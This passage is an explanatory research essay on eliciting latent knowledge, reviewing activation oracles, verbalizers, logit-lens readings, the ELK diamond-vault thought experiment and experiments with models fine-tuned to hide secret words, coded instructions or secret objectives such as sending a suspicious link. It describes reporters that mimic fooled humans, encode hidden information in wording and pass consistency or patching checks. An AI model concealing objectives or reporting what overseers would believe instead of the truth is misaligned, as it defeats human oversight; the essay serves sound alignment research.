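They also patched activations at many layers and tokens to look for a connection between answers and explanations. The patches that changed the model's answer most also tended to change its explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained with λ = 0. This is more direct evidence of a connection than a comparison of accuracies, but it doesn't show that the explanation draws on a stored answer. The explanation prompt contains the original question, so a model that works out its answer again would also depend on many of the same activations.

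One of their tests comes close to what this kind of training is meant to achieve. While Qwen was learning to explain its answers to real questions, it was also trained to answer multiple-choice questions made of nonsense words, without any explanations. Afterwards, it correctly explained the effect of hints for 90.5% of these questions. A model without the nonsense training did no better than chance at explaining the trained model's answers. On nonsense questions that had appeared in neither kind of training, the trained model scored 79.8%.

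So training the model to explain some of its behaviour also helped it explain behaviour it had learned separately. However, the questions were still about hints, and the model had to report the answer it would give to a slightly different prompt, which is another y in our notation. That answer might not exist anywhere in its activations until somebody asks for it, whereas the difference between alpha and beta should already be there when the model outputs "green".

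It is also unclear what coupling requires. When the researchers replaced some labels with random wrong ones, coupling appeared only if at least about 70% of the labels fitted the model's current behaviour. Yet it also appeared when all the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which agreed with the original Qwen's labels on only 53% of examples. Systematic errors may disrupt coupling less than random ones. But the share of its own behaviour that the model explained correctly did fall, from 88% to 69%.

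### Carry-over to a different dataset

Guo and colleagues trained and tested a separate model for each kind of question. Other experiments from 2026 started with a much more varied set of behaviours. An AI agent read language models' replies to thousands of real user prompts, picked out surprising replies, and edited the prompts until it found what caused them. For example, Gemma repeatedly misread the range of a simple function, but almost stopped doing so when the agent renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

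The researchers used these cases to train some models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, and others to write explanations of the causes. They then tested the models on a dataset of hints that had not appeared in training. Training on predictions about edits improved predictions about hints in both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Training on explanations helped noticeably only in the larger model, where the score for identifying influential hints rose from 0.59 to 0.68. Before training, the models were close to chance because they rarely mentioned a hint.

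This is a stricter test of carry-over because both the behaviour and the type of cause differed from those in training. But the trained models did not seem to use special access to themselves. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on Qwen3-8B's behaviour, predicted it as well as Qwen did, and Qwen, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it as well as Llama did. All the trained models were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the transcripts.

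This disagrees with Li and colleagues' result on hints, which used the same pair of models, and the reason is unknown. If the improvement comes from learning which edits usually matter, it won't help with an intermediate value that leaves no trace in the text. For example, a model could become very good at predicting that a changed table will change the colour without becoming any better at reporting the intermediate value, 12.

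### Training another model to read activations

A separate reader avoids some of these problems, because it can receive the activations without the text. LatentQA is a method for training such a reader, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It works as follows, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and Karvonen and colleagues, whose own readers build on it:

1. A language model writes an instruction that will affect another model's behaviour, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. It also writes a question about that behaviour, with the answer.
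2. The target model processes the instruction, often as part of a conversation, and the trainers record its activations.
3. The reader receives those activations and the question ("What is the assistant's tone?"), and fine-tuning makes the right answer more likely.

Earlier work had mostly tested readers trained this way on questions similar to those in their training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a reader that could answer any question about activations, including questions unlike those in its training. They trained a copy of the target model on about a million examples of three types: LatentQA-style questions, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and requests to predict the words just before or after the point the activations came from.

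The prompt to the oracle contains a placeholder for each activation. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, early in the network, and v is the target's activation, the method replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of the list of numbers, treated as a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it, so that activations from any layer have a suitable size.

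The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had fine-tuned to keep secrets. One set contained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each of which gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals, even though it had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Training the oracle on all three types of example gave the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models and four tests. This is some evidence that training on a wider range of questions helps with new ones.

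The secret word was new to the oracle and did not appear in the prompt. But each model's secret stayed the same throughout, like the cities in *Connecting the Dots*, and the oracle did not have to follow a calculation.

In another test, the secret changed with the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B received an instruction in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, and followed it without revealing it. The decoded instruction is an intermediate quantity between the coded text and the reply. The oracle recovered it in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. However, the oracle received activations from the whole prompt, including the coded text. It could have reconstructed that text and decoded it itself, because it was a copy of a model that could decode base64.

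*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a general obstacle to evaluating such readers. A reader that can reconstruct the text near an activation may answer from that text and do as well as one that reads the target's conclusions. In the next section's terms, such a reader may be closer to a human simulator than to a direct translator.

The training examples may even encourage this shortcut. To predict neighbouring words, a reader has to recover text, and the answers to the other questions follow from text that the target had read, such as the instruction to talk like a pirate or the review. None of the three types of example requires the reader to state the result of a calculation that the target did silently. A question about the difference between alpha and beta would ask for such a result, but a reader that recovered "17" and "5" could still answer it by subtracting.

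### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder is trained without questions or labelled answers. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer describes a single activation in words, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. The two are trained to make the reconstruction closer to the original. The hope is that the description has to mention whatever the activation represents, including intermediate values that nobody has labelled.

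*Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tests this hope directly. The experimenters used autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and about 900 competition problems from American middle schools and Hungarian high schools. The target models had to answer immediately, without written working. To make this easier, each prompt included ten examples and stated the problem five times. The verbalizer, which was given neither the problem nor the answer, described the activation at the last token before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

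The experimenters first measured how well the autoencoders could rebuild activations:

FVU = (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the average activation)

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect autoencoder and 1 for one that does no better than always guessing the same constant. Qwen's autoencoder scored above 1 on the maths problems. Much of the error was a constant offset, and after correcting for it, more than three-quarters of the rebuilt activations were closer to the originals than the constant guess was.

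A harder test asked how many cans of soup a dollar would buy, in versions of the problem that differed only in the price of a can. All three autoencoders scored worse than 1. Gemma's descriptions still reflected the price to some extent, but Qwen's did not seem to reflect it at all. If Qwen's descriptions didn't change with the price, they couldn't have contained an intermediate value that depends on it.

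Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions using instructions that the experimenters refined by comparing its grades with their own. The table covers the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each answered 45 correctly.

| The description... | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles out that answer | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
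| at least hints at steps that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| looks like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Some descriptions did contain intermediate values. In one problem, 12 boy scouts and 3 leaders need 3 bottles of water each, and Gemma had to find the total. It answered 45, and the description indicated that it had computed 15, the number of people. For a problem about the slope of a line through two points, the description included the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2.

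However, these are easy problems, and the verbalizer is a copy of a model that can solve them. If it can recover roughly what the problem was, it could add 12 and 3 itself. The experimenters call this confabulation. To test how well confabulated descriptions could work, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write descriptions in the verbalizer's style after seeing the problems but not the activations. A single attempt usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real description, but the best of ten attempts was as good. So accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the verbalizer read the steps from the activations rather than inferring them from the problem.

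The difference between right and wrong answers supports the same conclusion. A verbalizer that read the target's calculations should often find the faulty steps behind a wrong answer, but Gemma's descriptions hinted at such steps for only 14% of wrong answers. Confabulation could explain this pattern, because it's easier to invent steps that lead to a right answer than to a wrong one. But the target model might also guess when a problem is too hard, which would leave no steps to report.

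The experimenters looked for descriptions that revealed the mistake behind a wrong answer. In one of the best cases, Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number, a composite number that passes certain tests for primes, and 561 is the smallest. The experimenters removed the mistake from the description, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and used the difference to steer Gemma, which then answered 6.

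Two controls weaken this result, though it looks like the kind of causal evidence that patching provides. First, Claude Opus guessed the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Second, when such edits were tried on 65 problems, edits based on the problem's own description corrected 11 answers and edits taken from another problem corrected 10, so almost any disturbance might have helped.

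An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote convincing solutions that reached the right answer when it received activations from the text of the problem. But it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong, which is like reporting the correct value, 12, when the model had computed 15. The oracle was therefore most likely solving the problem itself.

### Reading the values without training a reader

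Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, recovered intermediate values much more successfully, without training a reader. They studied two far larger open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on problems followed by filler, such as a row of dots. The models wrote no working, but they could use the filler tokens for extra computation. On problems with several equations, the filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

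One such problem has this form:

ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?

The model has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, triple that to get 243 and subtract 79 to get 164. The researchers tried to recover the intermediate value da, which is 81. The prompt never states it, and nobody trained the model to report it at that point.

They used the logit lens, which takes the model's final readout, normally used to predict the next token, and applies it to activations from earlier layers. They applied it at every dot in the second half of the layers, subtracted the average result across problems to remove tokens that always score highly, and summed what remained. The correct value of da ranked among the top two numbers in 82.1% of the problems that DeepSeek answered correctly.

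Here, the reader could not have solved the problem, because the logit lens is a fixed operation that can't subtract 21 from 102, and it received no text. The researchers also gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the problem or the answer, and asked what the model had been thinking about. The result barely changed (82.6%), because the variable names and numbers were arbitrary and gave Sonnet no other clues.

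Sonnet helped much more on questions about facts, which makes those results less convincing. One type of question asks for the sum of two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 and 6). For DeepSeek, both numbers were in the top two in 35.2% of cases, and Sonnet raised this to 82.3%. But the list of tokens might also include "tungsten", and Sonnet knows its atomic number. When the researchers replaced the right numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still named both right numbers in 39.2% of cases. Brauer and colleagues conclude that Sonnet selects from numbers in the list, which fits the drop from 82.3%, but it also seems to sometimes supply them from its own knowledge.

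To test whether the model uses the information it stores at the dots, the researchers copied that information from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the second problem's possible next tokens. The copied information changed the output in 34.7% of pairs, but produced the first problem's answer in only 6.4%. The dots therefore influence the answer, but the model must also get information from elsewhere.

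The researchers repeated part of the analysis with a Jacobian lens, the method that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses to find the J-space (the patterns that make particular words more likely later). For the sums of two facts in DeepSeek, this lens found both facts and their total at the same layers and dots as the logit lens, with accuracies within two percentage points. Neither method trains a model on examples of reports, so neither tests whether training on some reports improves others. But both show that some intermediate values are already in a form close to the one the model uses for words, which the argument for easy transfer requires.

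Several differences could explain why this worked so much better than the verbalizers. Brauer and colleagues chose problems whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, read many positions instead of one, and asked only for the values, not for coherent reasoning. Their models were also larger and may have computed more of the intermediate steps. The method would miss a value that a model stores in a form unrelated to words, and the researchers make no claim about models that try to hide their reasoning.

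The activation oracle had failed on problems where DeepSeek got the sum of two facts wrong. On these problems, the logit lens still showed both facts at the dots, but not the correct total. A reader that was solving the problem itself would have added 74 and 6 and reported 80. The result suggests that DeepSeek had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

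## What does this imply for eliciting latent knowledge?

We can tell that an activation oracle has solved a problem itself, instead of reading the target model's work, because we know both the right answer and the target model's answer. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns cases where people can't check the answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center posed this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in December 2021.

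"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery while a camera films the room. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

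In the notation of the colour task:

x = the video so far and the proposed actions

z = what happens in the room

y = what the camera shows next

The trainers reward the predictor only for y, which the camera records, but they want a truthful report of z. In the abstract of a talk on this problem, Christiano gives the simpler example of a video model that works out the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame.

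Unlike the difference between alpha and beta, z may not correspond to anything in the predictor that a person would recognise. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor stores what occupies each point in space. The core difficulty, according to the announcement *ARC's first technical report*, is learning to map between these two descriptions.

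We also don't know how much of z the predictor computes. Christiano and colleagues argue that it must represent the tampering to predict accurately what a tampered camera will show. That seems right, but once a recording has replaced the live picture, the diamond's location no longer affects the video, so tracking it wouldn't improve the predictor's performance in training. The Othello models kept the information that their target depended on and represented the rest of the board less accurately. Similarly, this predictor might represent that the camera is showing a recording but not where the diamond went. A truthful report of the tampering would still be enough to reject the plan.

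### Two reporters with the same training loss

To get answers in words, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation. The trainers fine-tune the reporter on questions about the room that people can answer with confidence. For example, they could let a much weaker AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. This combines two kinds of transfer. The reporter draws on what the predictor learned from y, and the trainers hope that training it on labels for some values of z will enable it to report the others.

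At least two reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the state says what occupies each point in space, it searches for the diamond and reports where it is. A human simulator takes the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from them. Asked whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, they would answer as follows:

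| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | A hand, then a photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and replaces the picture undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes |

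The trainers can label the first three cases correctly but not the last.

Let b be what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. The trainers have to use b as the label because they don't have z. On questions where b = z, both reporters have the same loss. If people mislabel 1% of the training questions, the simulator copies their mistakes and matches every label, while the translator misses 1% of them, so training favours the simulator.

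In the vault, more labels of the same kind don't help, because they give b, which differs from z in exactly the cases that matter. One label was enough to correct the report of network B, the toy network that stored −24 instead of 12, because that label gave the true z.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits one of them. Someone watching the video may not think to check for that flaw, so a reporter that simulates the viewer will get the question wrong. A reporter that checks for all 100 will get it right, but using only concepts that people understand. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

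AI assistants could teach people that physics, but training a network to predict well may take much less computation than training one that can also explain what it has learned. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, but that model might have no concept of a diamond. Each proposal lets people label more cases correctly, but none guarantees that they can label every case.

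These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible predictor for which it would fail, however unlikely that predictor is. They do not claim that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

### Is reading the value cheaper than simulating a person?

One reason for optimism is that the predictor has to infer what is happening before it can predict the video, so much of the computation a translator needs is already done. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that translating what the predictor has inferred is the most natural way to answer questions. If later parts of the predictor use z to produce y, there must be some quick way to read z from its activations. A simulator, by contrast, has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the video.

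Suppose training minimises

L + λC

where L is the loss on the labelled questions, C is the reporter's cost (the number of operations it takes, say) and λ is a positive number. The two reporters have the same L, so training prefers the translator if its C is lower. The experiments on reuse give this some support, since fine-tuning often leaves existing computations and the form of their results largely intact.

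However, the translator may be more demanding. The predictor needs to read z only to produce video, and what is easy to turn into video may be hard to turn into words. *ELK Proposal* credits Leo Gao with the point that the translator probably becomes more demanding as predictors become more sophisticated, while simulating a person does not.

The simulator might also be able to copy its answer from the predictor. A predictor that models people has to predict what they will believe, so b may be one of its own intermediate quantities, and copying b could then take as little computation as reading z. This is a particular concern for language models, because their training text contains what people believed as well as what was true.

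In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would favour the translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

Given the same video, a human simulator always gives the same answer, while a translator's answer depends on what really happened. Some proposals therefore rewarded reporters whose answers changed with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can use that state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the video would think it 90% likely that the diamond is safe. The reporter could answer "stolen" in the 10% of cases where some arbitrary feature of the activations is highest. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without depending on whether the diamond had been stolen.

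The same problem affects patching experiments. If a report changes after a patch, it depends on the patched activations, but that dependence might be arbitrary. In the colour task we can require the report to change from 12 to 15, but when nobody knows z, we don't know what the new answer should be.

Another group of proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. A reporter could pass helpful information through its choice of wording. Restricting the wording would not be enough, because the reporter could encode the information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

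A proposal to train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with a reporter adapted from the previous reporter, is closer to reusing existing computations. For a very simple predictor, the translator might be the simplest reporter, and small updates might keep it truthful. The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, quite different way of predicting alongside the first. The translator then needs a new part, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for the cases where the predictor uses the second method. The resulting reporter would translate in some cases and simulate in others.

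*ELK Proposal* tries to make a human-readable z necessary for getting y right. The predictor has to do part of its reasoning inside a fixed simulation of a person, so it needs to give that person information in a usable form. If it passes on nonsense, it wastes the time spent in the simulation and its predictions get worse. In Evan Hubinger's counterexample, the predictor shows the simulated person footage from imaginary extra cameras. In training, this footage gives an accurate picture and helps with prediction. But some tampering would have fooled the extra cameras too, and the person wouldn't learn about it. The target may therefore require the predictor to produce information that people can use, but not to reveal everything relevant.

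### What consistency checks can rule out

A consistency check compares a reporter's answers to related questions. In the colour task, we could ask for the two numbers the model looked up, their difference and the colour, then check that the reported difference fits both the numbers and the colour. We would need the rule and the second table to do this, but not any of the true values.

This exposes reporters that make up each answer separately. A model that always gives the difference as 12 will fail whenever the two numbers it reports differ by something else. But a model that subtracts again when asked will pass, even if it never reads the value it used to find the colour. The human simulator can pass too, because it gives the beliefs of one person who has been fooled. It might answer that the diamond is on the pedestal, nobody entered and the camera works.

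Checks across many videos are harder to pass. Suppose that robbers who reach a certain fuse box always disable the camera and take the diamond. The human simulator would report in every such video that the robbers touched the box and left with nothing, which should make people suspicious. However, a reporter could avoid most such patterns by modelling the vault somewhat better than a person does, and this might still take much less work than a full translation.

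A truthful reporter can also fail a consistency check. If the colour model subtracts wrongly and stores 15, the truthful report is 17, 5 and 15, which is inconsistent. A penalty for inconsistency would train the model to report 12 instead, or to misreport one of the numbers it looked up. People also hold mistaken beliefs about which facts are compatible, and a reporter that gives the correct facts would fail checks based on those beliefs.

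Abram Demski's prize entry proposed a stronger check that resembles patching. An experimenter makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses one of the reporter's answers, then reruns the rest of the computation. People then judge whether the reporter's other answers have changed plausibly.

The Alignment Research Center describes a human simulator that would pass this kind of patching test. The reporter checks one fixed part of the activations for interference. If it finds none, it answers with what a person would believe from the video. If it finds some, it treats the altered activations as a code for a new fact and answers with what a person would believe given that fact. The smallest change that alters its answer will then be to those activations, and all its later answers will be plausible. Ordinary training may never produce such a contrived reporter.

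### Probes on models that make mistakes on cue

Experimenters can measure what usually happens by training a model to make known mistakes. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues did this early on in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using models that are now old. They fine-tuned eight models with up to 12 billion parameters separately on 12 kinds of question, which gave 96 fine-tuned models. Each answered correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and made systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 17 + 5 = 32 true.

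The researchers fitted linear probes to activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. They differ only in Bob's prompts. The researchers scored each probe by

gap recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

where A is the probe's AUROC for the true answer. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. A score of 1 means that the probe tracks the truth for Bob as well as the ceiling probe does for Alice.

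The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it still recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did almost as well on familiar examples as at the best layer. This rule doesn't need labels for Bob's prompts, so it could also be used when the model's output is untrustworthy. More varied wording made probing harder. In one model, Mistral 7B, the average score across methods fell from 0.63 to 0.41, although the best method only fell from 0.87 to 0.83.

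This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether training produces the translator or the human simulator. Bob's answers differ from Alice's on many of the training questions, so a probe that had learned Bob's beliefs would have done badly in training. In the vault, by contrast, a reporter that gives people's beliefs gets a perfect training score. The realistic alternative to learning the truth in these experiments was learning the model's own output. The researchers' "hard" questions also had known answers, and the models could mostly answer them when the prompt named Alice.

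### Models trained to keep a secret

More recent experiments try to recover what a model conceals, not just whether a statement is true. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, like the models in the activation-oracle tests. The training examples never contained the word, so each model had to infer it to give good hints, which makes the word z and the hints y. The examples also trained the models never to confirm a correct guess.

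The researchers made ten attempts on each model with each method. The table gives the share of models for which at least one attempt succeeded and the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Method | Models with at least one success | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Use prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Write the start of its answer ("My secret word is") | 15% | 2% |
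| The same, after three turns of the guessing game | 70% | 57.5% |
| Have another model guess from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

Many of the models could state the word, even though asking for it never worked. They did so when the researchers wrote the start of the answer after a few turns of the game.

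The best result, 95%, came from a model that saw only the hints, so an outside observer could recover z from y. People can't make that kind of inference when a tampered video looks perfect. The researchers don't expect guessing from the output to work for a model that is actively concealing an objective.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) later added two other kinds of secret. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions without revealing them. Versions of Gemma learned to give advice that assumed the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret.

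For these two kinds of secret, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time when it could see how the model completed an answer that the researchers had started. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own was also highly effective, perhaps because the secrecy training applied mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation.

Methods that examined activations usually helped the auditor too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it. When they asked for the secret directly, its representation was present in only some responses. This fits the experiments with the scrambled table, where networks computed p ± q only if the target required it. Examining activations worked better on ordinary questions, where the model needed the secret to respond well.

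The later study also gives reason to suspect that the logit-lens and autoencoder scores for the 20 models in the table are too high. In a previous draft of that study, the researchers trained the word-hiding and gender models only on examples about their secrets. This left the kind of constant bias that other researchers had found after narrow fine-tuning, and made it unrealistically easy to read the hidden word from activations. They corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples. The 20 models in the table were trained without any unrelated examples.

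### Unable to report, or disposed not to?

A model may fail to report z because no part of it can turn z into words, or because its training has made it deny or withhold what it could say. These two problems need different remedies. The experiments with Greek letters and colours probably show the first, since nobody trained those models to hide the rule, while the secret-keeping models clearly show the second.

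In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tested self-report fine-tuning as a remedy for unwillingness. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answered a factual question wrongly and, when asked, admitted that its answer was false. In the other half, it answered correctly and said so. None of the examples mentioned a hidden objective.

They then gave the model long tasks whose instructions included a secret objective, such as sending the user a suspicious link during a lesson, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards, they asked whether it had a secret objective. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of secret objectives that the model admitted to with the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective and scored 0. After the training, it scored 0.98. Follow-up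 questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

The objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could already state it, and training changed its willingness to do so. Training also made the model worse at following instructions in general. When a user's request conflicted with the developers' instructions, the model followed the developers 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Some of the confessions may therefore come from weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. The trained model also did much better than the original GPT-4.1 at reporting the objective when it read records of tasks the original had carried out. It must have been reporting from the text, because it had none of the activations from the original run.

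Li, Phuong and Tan acknowledge that their method requires a model that can already put its objective into words. A model that learned an objective from examples of behaviour might not be able to. So the method is unlikely to help if a colour-trained model represents the difference in a form it can't state. The method could still be a useful diagnostic. If a colour-trained model started to report the difference after learning to admit factual errors, it had probably been able to report it before. If it didn't, it might be unable to, or the honesty training might not have carried over.

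One of their variations is directly relevant to the vault. They used difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained it to describe those answers as false, which was correct but contradicted what it apparently believed, most of the carry-over to hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to describe the wrong answers as true, much of the carry-over returned. So the training worked better when the labels matched the model's beliefs than when they matched the facts.

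That helps if people avoid labelling cases they don't understand, but not if they label them anyway. A person who is fooled by a tampered video will label the diamond as safe. If the model internally represents the theft, this label trains it to report the opposite, which may also damage its answers to questions that people had labelled correctly. *Split Personality Training*, a more recent approach, also uses the model itself, training an internal persona to report on the model's latent knowledge. It too needs examples where the trainers know what an honest report would be.

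### What carries over when nobody can check z

Some conclusions from the toy tasks apply even when z can't be checked. A single well-measured failure is enough to show that training a model to get y right doesn't guarantee that it can report z. The failures on the colour task are especially relevant because the steps were simple and the model had ordinary words for every value. Reporting z would be harder for a predictor with concepts that people lack.

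The conditions for computing z also apply here. The predictor's training, not what people can verify, determines whether the target requires z and whether a shortcut is available. Before asking a reporter where the diamond is, we should ask whether the predictor had to track the diamond to predict the video.

Accuracy carries over to the vault much less well. A colour model that redoes the subtraction when asked still gives the right number, but a vault reporter that reworks the answer from what people can see gets it wrong when the tampering is undetectable. It could therefore score 100% on the questions people can check and 0% on undetectable thefts.

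The number of labels needed has the same limitation. If training on video let a reporter learn from fewer labels, this would show that the reporter was using something in the predictor. That could be z, or it could be the predicted video and the predictor's model of what people believe. For the same reason, a fluent description from a verbalizer is not evidence that it is reading z.

Researchers also choose their methods by how well those methods recover known answers. Cywiński and colleagues tuned their prompts and intervention strengths on a separate set of examples with known secrets. Five guesses from a logit lens are useful if somebody can recognise the right one. With an unknown z, researchers would have to fix the layer, the prompt and the number of guesses using cases they can check, as Mallen and colleagues did with their rule for choosing a layer. They would then have to accept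 the result for cases they can't check.

Patching could partly carry over. Researchers could find the activations that represent tampering in videos where it is obvious, insert them into the predictor's run on a video that looks normal, and see whether the reporter's answer changes. If it does, the reporter at least responds to that representation. But this would reveal a hidden theft only if the predictor represents obvious and undetectable tampering in the same way. Researchers can't confirm that without a known case of undetectable tampering.
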